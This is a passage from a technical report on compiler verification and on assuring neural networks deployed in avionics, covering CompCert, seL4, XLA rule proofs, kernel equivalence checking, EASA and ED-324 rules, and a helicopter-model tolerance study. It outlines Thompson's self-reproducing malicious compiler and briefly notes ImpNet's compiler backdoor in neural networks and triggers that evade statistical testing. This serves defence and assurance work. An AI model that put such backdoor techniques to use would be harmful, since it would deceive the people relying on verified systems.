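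The wrong-code errors that Csmith found in earlier versions of CompCert came from the unproved front end. Csmith also showed that CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor wrongly allowed memory offsets too large for their 16-bit field. But CompCert had none of the middle-stage bugs that Csmith found in all the other compilers. By early 2011, about six CPU-years of testing had found no wrong-code errors in CompCert's development version, according to a passage from the study quoted in *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019). That version was the only compiler in the study in which Csmith found no such errors.

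The engine maker MTU uses CompCert for the controllers of emergency diesel generators in nuclear power plants. It had run its previous compiler with all optimization off, to keep the object code traceable and reduce the risk of compiler errors. With CompCert it could turn optimization on. Kästner and colleagues report that this cut the estimated worst-case processor load by about 28% and stack memory by about 40%. But CompCert did not support the old compiler's way of marking interrupt routines, so MTU had to write that part by hand in assembly language, which CompCert's proof does not cover.

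Aviation took longer. *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software* (Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues, 2012) evaluated CompCert for Level A flight-control software at Airbus. In early 2026, CompCert was qualified for a computer on the ATR 42 and 72 regional airliners. According to the CompCert project, this was the first time a developer could claim certification credit for using a compiler on critical avionics software.

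The credit matters because DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, sets a condition on the use of proofs about source code. According to AbsInt, such a proof counts towards the objectives for executable code only if the developer shows that compilation preserves the proved property. CompCert's theorem helps to show this. According to Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation*, source-level proofs can now replace some object-code tests.

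### seL4: checking one compilation at a time

Translation validation makes no claim about the compiler in general. It checks that one particular output means the same as its input. The best-known large example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor. By 2009 its developers had proved that its C code met its specification, but the proof assumed a correct compiler. They could not simply switch to CompCert, partly because the two projects had defined the meaning of C separately. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein published a way to check the binary that GCC had produced:

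1. Take the formal version of each C function from the existing proof and convert it into a graph of simple operations.
2. Convert the corresponding machine code into a graph of the same kind, using a formal model of the ARM processor's instructions.
3. Match each function's inputs, outputs and loops in the two graphs.
4. Ask an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical conditions, for an input on which the machine code does something the C function does not allow.
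5. For loops, show that if the two versions agree before a pass, they still agree after it.

If the solver proves that no such input exists, the function passes. For the Ada remainder function, the solver would look for values of A and B, with B not zero, for which the machine code returns something other than `A rem B`. There are none, so the added branch passes without anyone having to notice it or write a requirement for it.

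The method handled the kernel at GCC's first optimization level and most of it at the second. The proof did not cover hand-written assembly or start-up code, and it assumes that the processor behaves like its model. The check has to run again after each compilation, and a solver may time out even when the compiled code is correct.

### Thompson's malicious compiler

All of this concerns honest mistakes. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a deliberate attack in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust":

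1. Change the C compiler so that it recognises the Unix login program and adds code that accepts a secret password.
2. Change it again so that it recognises its own source code and inserts both changes into the new compiler.
3. Compile this version, install the binary, and delete both changes from the source.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean. But anyone who rebuilds the compiler with the installed binary gets another malicious compiler.

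Qualification would probably miss the attack, because reviewers would read clean source code and a test suite would be unlikely to contain the login program. CAST-12's sample programs would not trigger it for the same reason. An engineer who compared the actual login executable with its source would find an unexplained branch.

CompCert's proof would not rule out the attack either, because it applies to the compiler's source code. A separate compiler, for the language OCaml, turns that source into a running program, and a malicious one could corrupt CompCert. Valex would not detect this, because it compares the executable with assembly code that the corrupted CompCert produced, but it could detect a malicious assembler or linker.

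The seL4 method is the best suited to catching the attack because it would compare the login binary with the C source for all inputs, and the secret password would be a counterexample. The checker has to be trustworthy too, but it can be written by different people and run on different tools.

David A. Wheeler later developed diverse double-compiling, a way to test a suspect compiler directly. An engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the final binary with the suspect compiler's binary. The two should match exactly if compilation is deterministic and the suspect binary came from that source.

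Researchers have since built ImpNet, a compiler attack on neural networks. They argue in their Light Blue Touchpaper post, *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, that trusting a model requires knowing the origin of everything that went into it, including the compiler and even the order of the training data.

### Proving a deep-learning compiler's rules

Researchers have proved individual parts of production deep-learning compilers correct. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) addresses XLA, Google's compiler for neural networks. XLA's algebraic simplifier has 175 rules, each of which replaces a group of operations with a more efficient equivalent. The operations act on tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of axes, such as a list (one axis) or a table (two).

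One of their examples shows that a rule can be right for lists but wrong for tables. Given a list of four numbers, y0 to y3, one side of the rule keeps the first two, y0 and y1, and the other keeps every second one, y0 and y2. Both sides then replace everything from position 1 onwards with zero, leaving y0 and 0. On a 4×4 table, the same operations leave a 2×2 block, but they replace a number with zero only if both its row and its column are at position 1 or later. The top-right and bottom-left numbers therefore remain, and they differ between the two sides.

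For each rule, TensorRight calculates a number of axes beyond which no new kind of counterexample can appear, so it only has to check cases up to that number. These checks cover tensors of any size. It proved 115 of the 175 rules, 108 of them in under a second each. It also proved a more general form of a padding rule that XLA's programmers had restricted because, according to a comment in the code, they did not want to think through the excluded case.

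TensorRight handles true/false values, integers and real numbers. It could express none of the 29 rules that depend on how a tensor is laid out in memory, such as reshaping, and only one of the 10 that involve functions like exponentials and powers. The researchers also rewrote each rule in TensorRight's own language, so the proof would not catch a mistake in XLA's implementation of a correct rule. Random testing can catch some of these mistakes. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 142 resolved compiler bugs from a testing programme partly inspired by Csmith.

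### Checking whole models and individual kernels

Other tools apply translation validation to a finished model. Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks*, compared the single-device version of a model with the version that runs across many chips. Their tool, Scalify, applies known equivalences to both graphs of operations until the outputs fall into the same equivalence class or it finds where the graphs stop matching. Because large models repeat similar layers, Scalify can reuse most of its work. It verified models as large as Llama-3.1-405B (405 billion parameters) within minutes on an ordinary machine.

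Scalify detected and located 17 of 19 known bugs and exposed five new ones in Amazon's software. One bug was a reshape that gave a tensor the expected dimensions but put its numbers in the wrong order. TrainVerify, an earlier system, also aims at a formal proof, but Zulkifli and colleagues say it can take days on very large models. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) contrasts TrainVerify with TTrace, which compares intermediate results within a tolerance and so gives only empirical evidence.

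A graph can be correct while the code for one of its operations is wrong. On a graphics processor (GPU), that code consists of small programs called kernels. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents Volta, which runs two kernels on symbols instead of numbers to get a formula for each output, then tries to prove that the two kernels' formulas are equal. Volta verified matrix multiplications, convolutions and attention, the central operation of language models, in under three minutes each. The kernels must have fixed tensor sizes and memory addresses that do not depend on the data, as machine learning kernels usually do.

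In *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026) tried a similar approach on 6,988 AI-written GPU programs that had all passed tests on random inputs. Their tool, Dirigo, picks one position in the output and uses a solver to check whether any input could make the optimized program differ from the reference there. It found 600 faulty programs and showed that 1,646 were correct at every output position. It ran out of time on 1,175 and could not handle another 1,872.

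One faulty program added up only half of the numbers in each column. The next operation, GELU, turns strongly negative numbers into almost exactly zero. On typical inputs, both the full sum and the half sum were strongly negative, so the final outputs nearly matched. Across 400,000 sampled output positions, the largest difference was 0.0005, well below the test's tolerance of 0.01. A solver can expose the error by searching directly for inputs that make the sum less negative. Random testing with a tolerance would almost never find those inputs.

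### Why a proof over real numbers does not cover rounding

Volta and Dirigo treat floating-point numbers as real numbers, which never need rounding. Both tools would therefore accept a kernel that reordered the earlier sum of 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1, even though the reordering can change the single-precision answer from 1 to 0.

Two programs can be proved equal over the real numbers and still give very different results in the floating-point arithmetic that processors use. Driscoll and colleagues use Volta to prove that two versions of softmax are equal in this sense. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by dividing e^x for each score x by the sum of all those exponentials. One version follows the formula directly, while the other, from the widely used FlashAttention, subtracts the largest score first. For four scores of 100, the right answer is 0.25 each. But e^100 is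 about 2.7 × 10^43, and single precision only goes up to about 3.4 × 10^38, so the first version divides infinity by infinity and returns an error value. The FlashAttention version computes e^0 instead and returns 0.25.

A checker that demanded identical bits would reject nearly all optimized kernels, which is a good reason to work with real numbers anyway. Driscoll and colleagues point out that these kernels almost never match the reference bit for bit, because most optimizations reorder arithmetic. CompCert avoids the problem by preserving floating-point arithmetic as the source specifies it, but doing the same for neural networks can slow them down. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported loss of about 20% of matrix-multiplication speed from fixing the order of additions.

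One might try to add a limit on rounding error to the real-number proof. When a processor adds n numbers, the error is at most roughly

(n − 1) × u × (sum of their magnitudes)

where u is half the gap between 1 and the next larger number in the format. For 4,096 numbers in single precision, u is about 0.00000006 and the limit is about 0.02% of the sum of the magnitudes. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in neural networks, u is about 0.004. The limit is then 16 times the sum of the magnitudes, which is useless. Hardware usually adds bfloat16 products in single precision for this reason, but worst-case limits still grow from layer to layer.

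Yang, Deng and colleagues instead checked whether versions of a GPU kernel produce identical bits. Their tool reads the compiled code, reconstructs the order of additions and the points where rounding occurs, and accepts two versions as identical only if these match. They ran it on 51,152 compiled configurations of 47 kernels, in five floating-point formats. All versions that the tool certified as identical returned the same bytes on every test input. However, it often fails to recognise identical versions. For one attention kernel, it sorted the configurations into 2,655 groups, although their outputs formed only 266.

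This would let a team change a kernel's settings to make it faster and know that its earlier test results still apply. It would not show that the original kernel was correct. The tool checks assembly code rather than the final machine code, so the vendor's last translation step is left unchecked, as the linker was under CAST-12.

Instead of requiring exact equality, *ProCerDCL* (2026) uses statistics to check whether a probability meets a chosen bound for a specified distribution of inputs. For example, if 2,995 inputs drawn independently from that distribution all stay within tolerance, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs from it would exceed the tolerance. The result applies only to that distribution, so a backdoor could go undetected if its trigger never occurs in ordinary data. A proof over all inputs would have to account for the trigger.

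### Why quantization needs a different theorem

Quantization replaces the function a model computes with a different one, whereas ordinary rounding is a side effect of computing the right function. A model that only multiplied its input by the weight from the earlier 8-bit example would return 0.1234 for an input of 1, and its quantized version would return 0.125. The two are therefore not exactly equivalent, even over real numbers, and no better solver could prove that they are.

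A theorem could instead bound the difference. In the same example, rounding changes each weight by at most 0.0025. If a neuron computes a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs of magnitude 1, the result can change by at most 2.5. If the rounding errors are independent and evenly spread, the typical change is only about 0.05. The guaranteed bound is about 50 times larger, and it usually gets looser as the errors pass through more layers. Such bounds can be useful for small networks, but for a large language model they would probably be too loose to rule out any answer.

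It is more practical to check quantization and compilation separately. Engineers can treat the rounding rule as a specification and check that applying it to the checkpoint produces every stored integer. They can then check the compiler's output against the quantized model. If the hardware multiplies and adds integers, exact equality is a realistic test for those steps, because integer sums are the same in any order. However, rescaling the results reintroduces floating-point rounding, and many deployed language models quantize only their weights and still calculate in floating point.

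Neither check can establish whether the quantized model is good enough for its purpose. A team has to decide which changes in behaviour it can accept, and test the quantized model against that requirement.

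## Aviation's draft rules for implementing a trained model

Two sets of draft rules apply avionics practice to neural networks, and both treat translating a trained model as a stage that needs its own evidence. EASA, Europe's aviation safety regulator, sets out its expectations in non-binding concept papers. EUROCAE and SAE International, an American engineering standards body, are jointly writing a standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

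### The W-shaped process

Aviation engineers usually draw the development of a system as a V. They break the requirements for the aircraft into requirements for systems and then for software down the left side, and write the code at the bottom. They test the code, the systems and then the aircraft up the right side, each against the requirements at the same height on the left.

In 2020, EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean proposed a W for machine learning. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe its steps, which run roughly as follows:

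1. Set requirements for the machine-learning component.
2. Collect, label and divide the data.
3. Choose the metrics, the candidate architectures and the training environment.
4. Train the model.
5. Evaluate the trained model on test data that played no part in training.
6. Convert the model for the target hardware.
7. Verify the converted model there and integrate it into the system.
8. Check independently that the team managed the data and the training properly.
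9. Verify the component against its requirements.

The first V runs from the requirements down to training and up to the evaluation in step 5. The second runs down to implementation and back up through verification on the target. Conventional software has a single V with compilation at the bottom, and most testing comes after compilation. Machine-learning teams do much of their testing before the trained model is translated for the target, so the second V requires them to test again afterwards. Cima and colleagues consider it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after the model moves from the development environment to the operational one.

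### What EASA asks of the trained model

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, turns the W into numbered objectives. Its "trained model" is the reference checkpoint and its "inference model" is the deployed artifact. These objectives matter most for the translation:

| Stage | Objective | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety assessment | SA-01 | Assess the system's safety, including the risks that machine learning adds |
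| Trained model | LM-06 | Document any optimization after training that may change behaviour, such as quantization, and assess its effect |
| Trained model | LM-09 | Measure performance on the test data |
| Trained model | LM-15 | Write a description of the final model |
| Translation | IMP-04 | Identify every conversion and optimization, and the tools and hardware involved, and validate the effect on the model |
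| Translation | IMP-05 | Build the running software or hardware under suitable assurance processes, such as DO-178C for software |
| Running model | IMP-06 | Verify that no step of the translation has harmed the model's defined properties |
| Running model | IMP-07 | Assess how the training platform differs from the one used for verification |
| Running model | IMP-08 | Measure performance again on the test data and explain any difference |

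Under SA-01, developers choose performance metrics and use them to calculate how likely each kind of failure is. A small change in performance can greatly change that likelihood. Suppose a runway detector misses the runway in 2% of camera frames, and the system fails only after three misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of failure on any three frames is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. If quantization raises the miss rate to 3%, the chance more than triples, to 27 in a million. Misses in successive frames are rarely independent, so the real figures would probably be higher.

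Objective IMP-08 requires this second measurement, which is made on the running model. The paper's safety chapter cites IMP-06 instead, which looks like a numbering mistake.

EASA also expects developers to estimate how much worse the model will do on new data than on its training data. The concept paper gives one theoretical limit on that gap:

gap < √((d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N)

N is the number of training examples, δ is the chance that the limit fails to hold, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern this type of model can fit. If N = 60,000, δ = 0.05 and d = 60,000 (close to the number of weights in LeNet-5), the limit is about 0.83, so the error rate on new data could be up to 83 percentage points higher than on the training data. EASA acknowledges that for large models such limits are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of data.

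A separate test set works much better. With 10,000 independent test inputs, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most about 1.2 points above the measured one. That bound applies only to the model tested, which is a good reason to rerun the test on the deployed artifact. It also holds only if nobody used the test set to choose the model. If a team tried twenty quantization settings and kept the one with the best test score, that score would overstate the model's accuracy. For this reason, Cima and colleagues warn that developers must carefully control repeated use of the test set.

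### Conversion, optimization and the model that runs

The second V begins with conversion, in which developers freeze the weights, remove the parts of the model that only training needs, and usually change the file format. These changes should not alter the model's behaviour, and IMP-04 requires developers to confirm that they do not.

The concept paper allows optimization in the second V only if it does not change the model's behaviour or performance. Any other optimization has to go back to the first V, where developers evaluate the optimized model as a trained model. The paper's examples make this boundary unclear. LM-06 names quantization as an optimization that may change behaviour, but the list of optimizations allowed in the second V includes a switch to fixed-point arithmetic. That switch is a form of quantization, because fixed-point numbers are whole multiples of a fixed step.

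In practice, the line depends on a tolerance, which is how far the running model's outputs may differ from the trained model's. Under IMP-01, developers state this tolerance in advance. Suppose a model estimates the distance to a runway and the tolerance is 1 metre. A fixed-point version that never differs by more than 0.6 metres in verification could stay in the second V, but one that differs by 12 metres would have to go back to the first. EASA does not say how to choose the tolerance, and a loose one would allow almost any optimization.

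The second allowed optimization, Winograd's method for convolutions, shows why a tolerance is needed even when the mathematics is exact. To slide a filter with weights g0, g1, g2 across inputs d0 to d3, a program normally needs six multiplications for two outputs. Winograd's method needs four:

m1 = (d0 − d2) × g0

m2 = (d1 + d2) × (g0 + g1 + g2) / 2

m3 = (d2 − d1) × (g0 − g1 + g2) / 2

m4 = (d1 − d3) × g2

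first output = m1 + m2 + m3

second output = m2 − m3 − m4

The factors that contain only weights can be computed once, in advance. Over real numbers, the two methods give identical results. In single precision, with inputs of 1, 0, 100,000,000 and 0 and weights of 1, 0 and 0, the ordinary method gives 1 for the first output. Winograd's method rounds away the 1 when it computes m1, and gives 0. Real layers seldom mix numbers of such different sizes, but smaller errors of the same kind are routine.

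Checks under IMP-06 and IMP-08 can produce different results for the same artifact. Suppose the checkpoint and the artifact each misclassify 100 of 10,000 test images, but not the same 100. Their accuracy is identical, so the IMP-08 check reveals no problem, but they can disagree on as many as 200 images. The IMP-06 check would reveal this if the developer had listed agreement with the checkpoint among the properties to preserve. EASA expects that developers will need specific methods for IMP-06, such as formal proof.

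Under IMP-07, developers can skip the comparison of platforms if they verify all of the model's properties by running it on the target hardware. Otherwise they have to account for differences such as the choice of mathematical library. Graphics processors are themselves a problem, because EASA considers that existing guidance does not cover features such as their non-deterministic pipelining.

When a company buys a model that a supplier has already compiled, EASA waives most of the trained-model tests and the objectives for the translation itself, but keeps IMP-06. Without access to the original model or the supplier's evidence, the buyer probably could not show that the translation preserved the model's properties.

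### What EASA has proposed since 2024

EASA grades AI systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1 they assist a person, at Level 2 they work with a person as a team, and at Level 3 they act with little or no human involvement. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E, which depend on how bad a failure would be.

On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed rules on AI. The agency describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that they set out a general framework, which a second proposal is to connect to the existing rules for each area of aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the framework will at first limit how critical an AI system may be. It also bars safety-related systems from learning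 while in operation. Developers would have to retrain them offline and release each update through a controlled process. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the agency was moving toward the domain-specific requirements.

Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper followed on 3 June 2026, and consultation closed on 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds Level 3 systems and further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the proposal's opening chapters, reports that it keeps the W-shaped process and extends the first V to cover training scenarios and knowledge bases.

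The post also describes a new idea called net safety benefit, under which an AI system that demonstrably makes flying safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual, within limits. Designers of conventional systems can sometimes justify a lower level for a different reason, when independent parts back each other up, but Issue 02 ruled this out for items inside a machine-learning component.

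### ED-324/ARP6983

The joint standard is meant to give developers a detailed process like the one DO-178C provides for ordinary software. Its central unit is the machine learning constituent. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, defines a constituent as one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. A constituent may contain several pieces of software and hardware, or be part of one piece. The existing standards still apply to everything outside it.

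The two Vs meet at a written description of the model. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) describes this step in an interim version of the standard. Engineers design a model that meets the constituent's requirements, then refine it into one or more item descriptions, which other engineers implement on the target. If part of a network runs on an ordinary processor and part on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits, each part gets its own description. Engineers then develop the processor code under DO-178C and the FPGA design under DO-254, the hardware counterpart.

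The first issue covers only supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples with known answers, and only if training ends before the model enters service. Developers cannot use it for anything above Level C. It also leaves out information security, which EUROCAE plans to treat in a separate report, so a developer could follow the standard in full without considering whether someone had tampered with the compiler. EASA's concept paper does include security objectives.

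Because of the Level C limit, the strictest part of the avionics precedent, DO-178C's extra rule for code that the compiler adds, does not yet apply to any neural network under these rules. It applies only at Level A, where neither this standard nor Issue 02 allows machine learning. At Level C, the software that runs an approved neural network needs only statement coverage, and developers don't have to look for untraceable object code in it.

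The standard's main goal for implementation, semantics preservation, partly fills the gap. Gauffriau and colleagues describe it as requiring developers to preserve the model's meaning at every step, including the step from code to executable. This requirement on the compiler's output is stricter than DO-178C's for ordinary Level C software. However, tests of equivalent behaviour can miss an added branch that no test input reaches, and objective 9 is meant to find such branches.

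The standard is also late. In August 2025 the working group was going through about 1,800 comments from a first SAE ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the group's status page, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 for the standard and June 2027 for the supporting information, the use cases and a study of reinforcement learning.

### Why the model description has to be unambiguous

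In the earlier max-pooling example, Keras and PyTorch pad the same 3×3 grid differently and get different results. Back-to-back testing would reveal the disagreement but not which result the designers wanted. The description is needed to settle that, so it has to be precise. If the design document specifies only "max pooling with padding", both implementations comply with it.

NNEF, the exchange format that Gauffriau and colleagues chose, requires the designer to specify the padding for each side. In the Keras version, the padding is (0, 1) for both height and width, meaning no cells before the data and one after. In the PyTorch version, it is (1, 1) for both. An implementer can follow either version without knowing which framework trained the model, and a reviewer can point to the line that a faulty implementation violates.

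The description must also specify what goes into the extra cells. In NNEF, the "ignore" setting for max pooling is equivalent to filling them with the lowest number the format can hold, so that they never affect the maximum. Suppose a programmer fills them with zeros instead, and the grid holds −1 to −9. Under PyTorch's padding, the top-left window contains the −1 and three extra cells. The correct answer is −1, but the program returns 0. Testing with LeNet-5 would not reveal this mistake, because the model applies ReLU before each pooling step, which removes negative numbers. The error would appear only when someone reused the code for a model that pools before applying ReLU.

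Gauffriau and colleagues want the description to specify the order of operations too. They translate the description into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens mark the data that is ready. An operation can run once all its inputs have tokens, and it then produces tokens for the operations that need its result. They use the net to show that a model split between several processors behaves like the original. The argument covers the order of operations and the movement of data, so engineers still need to check the rounding inside each operation.

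A person should be able to trace the generated code back to the description. Developers must fix the schedule and memory use in advance so that they can calculate the longest time the program could take. Common deployment frameworks don't settle much of the schedule and memory use until the model runs.

There is less agreement on how exact the match must be. Gauffriau and colleagues write that the target should exactly reproduce the training framework's execution, whereas EASA allows tolerances. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) later refined the notion and applied it to several industrial models.

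### The missing link from requirements to weights

With a complete description of the model, engineers can trace the weights into the code and the executable, but not back to a reason for having them. SAE International and EUROCAE raise this objection themselves. In conventional avionics, people design software for other people to read, and they can trace the source code to functional requirements. A machine develops the low-level design of a neural network, and the group says this design "is not directly traceable to functional needs."

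The group responds by putting requirements on things people can still control, including the data, the training process and the performance of the trained model. For instance, a requirement to recognise runways in rain becomes a requirement for enough correctly labelled images of rainy runways, plus a maximum error rate on separate rainy test images. The presentation even calls safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The limit to Level C and the ban on learning in service are further safeguards, because the group does not treat the new evidence as a full replacement for the old.

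EASA relies heavily on the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the model is meant to work. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Proposed Issue 03 calls the domain a "proxy" for traceability. Although developers cannot trace an output to the requirement that produced it, they can show that the input lay within conditions they had declared and tested.

The value of this depends on how well the tests cover those conditions. Under Issue 02, developers evaluate performance across all pairs of the domain's parameters, for both the trained model and the finished constituent. If there are four parameters (weather, time of day, distance and runway surface) with five values each, there are 625 full combinations but only 150 pairs of values, and each test covers six pairs. A few dozen well-chosen tests could therefore cover every pair. But if the model fails only in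 rain, at dusk, on a concrete runway, those tests could miss the failure, because they might include each pair of these conditions but never all three together.

This approach can provide good evidence that a model does what its developers want under ordinary conditions, but it is much weaker at ruling out behaviour that nobody wanted. In conventional software, an engineer who finds code without a requirement knows that something is wrong. In a neural network, no weight has its own requirement, so a weight that serves a hidden function looks like any other. EASA's concept paper uses robustness tests and explanations of the model's behaviour to reduce this risk, but neither lists everything the model can do.

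### The FAA's approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles but has no list of objectives comparable to EASA's. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed once training ends, from learning AI, which keeps changing in use. Conventional assurance suits learned AI much better, because evidence about a fixed model remains valid until someone changes the model. The draft standard makes the same distinction by excluding online learning.

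The roadmap also warns against personifying AI, because treating a system as responsible for its actions could obscure the duties of the people who design and operate it. EASA instead builds its framework around how a system and a person share authority. Both agencies want the amount of evidence to depend on the risk and favour starting with less critical uses.

The FAA's roadmap has no counterpart to IMP-04 or IMP-06 for the translation from checkpoint to artifact. The FAA intends to draw on industry consensus standards, and the group writing ARP6983 presented its draft at an FAA technical meeting in August 2025. Until the standard is published, an American applicant has to agree with the FAA on suitable evidence for each project. A European applicant has to do much the same, but can start from EASA's published objectives.

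## Testing semantics preservation on two helicopter models

EASA does not specify how far a deployed model may differ from the trained one. Valot and colleagues, of Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, calculate a tolerance from the performance requirements that the trained model has already met. They tried the method on two small neural networks, one that estimates a helicopter's weight in flight and one that estimates the mechanical loads on it.

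### Repeat, reproduce or bound

A team that has verified the checkpoint must still show that the deployed model is just as good. It could repeat every verification step on the target hardware and correct the implementation whenever a property fails, or it could work out exactly how the training framework computes each result and reproduce that on the target, bit for bit. Gauffriau and colleagues had called for exact reproduction, but Valot and colleagues consider it very laborious, and the work applies to only one version of a framework that changes regularly.

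Under the proposed alternative, data scientists check the checkpoint against the correct answers and leave some margin below each limit. Implementation engineers then check that the deployed model's outputs stay within a distance ε of the checkpoint's. The engineers don't need to know the correct answers or which metrics the data scientists used.

### Four levels of description

How far the outputs differ depends on how much of the computation the two models share. The paper distinguishes four semantic levels, each of which includes the one before:

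| Level | What the description specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | Mathematical functions on real numbers | The number format |
| SL1 | The number format, and what happens when a result does not fit it | The order of additions |
| SL2 | The order of every elementary operation, and the formulas that approximate functions such as exponentials | When the hardware rounds |
| SL3 | The registers, arithmetic units and rounding mode | Nothing: the outputs match bit for bit |

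An 8-bit integer can hold values from −128 to 127, so an SL1 description has to specify what 127 + 1 gives.

The step from SL2 to SL3 can change results in less obvious ways. A processor that keeps three significant digits could compute 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 in two ways. If it rounds the product first, 1.0201 becomes 1.02 and the answer is 0. A fused multiply-add instruction rounds only at the end and gives 0.0001. The compiler chooses whether to use that instruction, so the same C code can produce either answer. The compiler can also change a result by moving a number from a wide register to memory, which rounds it.

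Matching the checkpoint at a higher level makes ε smaller but takes more effort. The researchers describe their models in ONNX, a widely supported exchange format that mostly stays at SL0. ONNX records number formats but does not define what happens when a result falls outside their range, and some of its operator definitions lack important details. The exporter, code generator and compiler determine whatever ONNX leaves unspecified.

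### Deriving the error budget

For a given input, let f be the correct answer, f₁ the checkpoint's output and f₂ the deployed model's output. The deployed model's error has two parts:

f₂ − f = (f₂ − f₁) + (f₁ − f)

The size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes. So if f₂ is within ε of f₁ on every test input,

largest error of the deployed model ≤ largest error of the checkpoint + ε

The weight estimator's largest allowed error is 1.0 and the checkpoint's largest error is 0.55, which leaves about 0.45 for the implementation. (The paper gives 0.44, presumably because of rounding.) Averaging the same inequality over all test inputs gives a budget for the mean absolute error, or MAE:

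MAE of the deployed model ≤ MAE of the checkpoint + ε

Here the limit is 0.07 and the checkpoint scores 0.053, so ε can be at most 0.017. The paper repeats the exercise for eight metrics, six of which are shown here:

| Metric | Checkpoint | Requirement | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum error | 0.55 | at most 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.053 | at most 0.07 | 0.017 |
| Mean squared error | 0.005 | at most 0.006 | 0.014 |
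| Mean percentage error (as a fraction) | 0.079 | at most 0.09 | 0.009 |
| Bias (average signed error) | −0.017 | at most 0.03 in size | 0.012 |
| R² | 0.841 | at least 0.83 | 0.008 |

R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the model accounts for. The checkpoint only just meets the R² requirement, so this requirement limits the tolerance for the whole model to 0.008, less than half of what the MAE would allow.

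The formula behind that 0.008 contains a mistake. R² equals 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true values. If the checkpoint's error on an input is d and the implementation adds e, the squared error rises by e² + 2de. The paper limits the average of 2de to 2ε times the size of the bias, which is wrong because positive and negative errors cancel in the bias but need not cancel in the average of 2de.

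If two predictions have errors of +0.05 and −0.05, their bias is 0, so for ε = 0.01 the formula limits the rise in mean squared error to 0.0001. But if the implementation moves the errors to +0.06 and −0.06, the mean squared error rises from 0.0025 to 0.0036, an increase of 0.0011, or 11 times that limit. The correct worst case uses the MAE instead of the bias. With the published figures, this cuts the weight estimator's tolerance from 0.008 to roughly 0.003. The load model's tolerance, for which R² is again among the strictest metrics, falls from 0.015 to roughly 0.003.

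### The two models and their results

The weight estimator is a recurrent network. It takes a sequence of measurements, with 20 features at each of 16 time steps, passes them through three bidirectional LSTM layers and a final dense layer, and outputs one number. The load model has three dense layers with ReLU. The researchers built both models in Keras in 32-bit floating point, and tested the weight estimator on 4,288 samples and the load model on 2,000.

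The researchers always had to edit the exported ONNX model before a code generator would accept it. For the load model, they used onnx2c and ACETONE, two open-source generators that turn ONNX models into C code. Neither supported the LSTM operator, so the researchers rebuilt the weight estimator by hand in SCADE, a design tool for safety-critical software, and generated the C code from that. They ran the C code on an NXP T1042, a PowerPC processor for embedded systems. To try other number formats, they modified ONNX Runtime, the standard software for running ONNX models, and ran it on an Intel server.

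The table gives the largest difference from the checkpoint on any test sample, with the paper's verdict:

| Format and platform | Weight estimator (limit 0.008) | Load model (limit 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit float, server | 0.0000006, pass | not reported |
| 32-bit float, server | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000003, pass |
| 32-bit float, C code on the T1042 | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000007, pass (both generators) |
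| 16-bit float, server | 0.003, pass | 0.002, pass |
| bfloat16, server | 0.02, fail | 0.01, fail |
| 16-bit integer, server | 0.0004, pass | 0.002, pass |
| 14-bit integer, server | 0.002, pass | 0.01, fail |
| 12-bit integer, server | 0.02, fail | 0.03, fail |
| 10-bit integer, server | 0.03, fail | 0.1, fail |

Two of the load model's verdicts do not follow from the printed figures. The paper marks bfloat16 and 14-bit integers as failures, although their errors of 0.01 are below the limit of 0.015. The true errors could be as high as 0.0199 if the researchers truncated the figures instead of rounding them, but the paper does not state that they did. Both formats would fail either way under the corrected limit of about 0.003. For the weight estimator, the correction makes the 16-bit floating-point result too close to the limit to judge and leaves the other verdicts unchanged.

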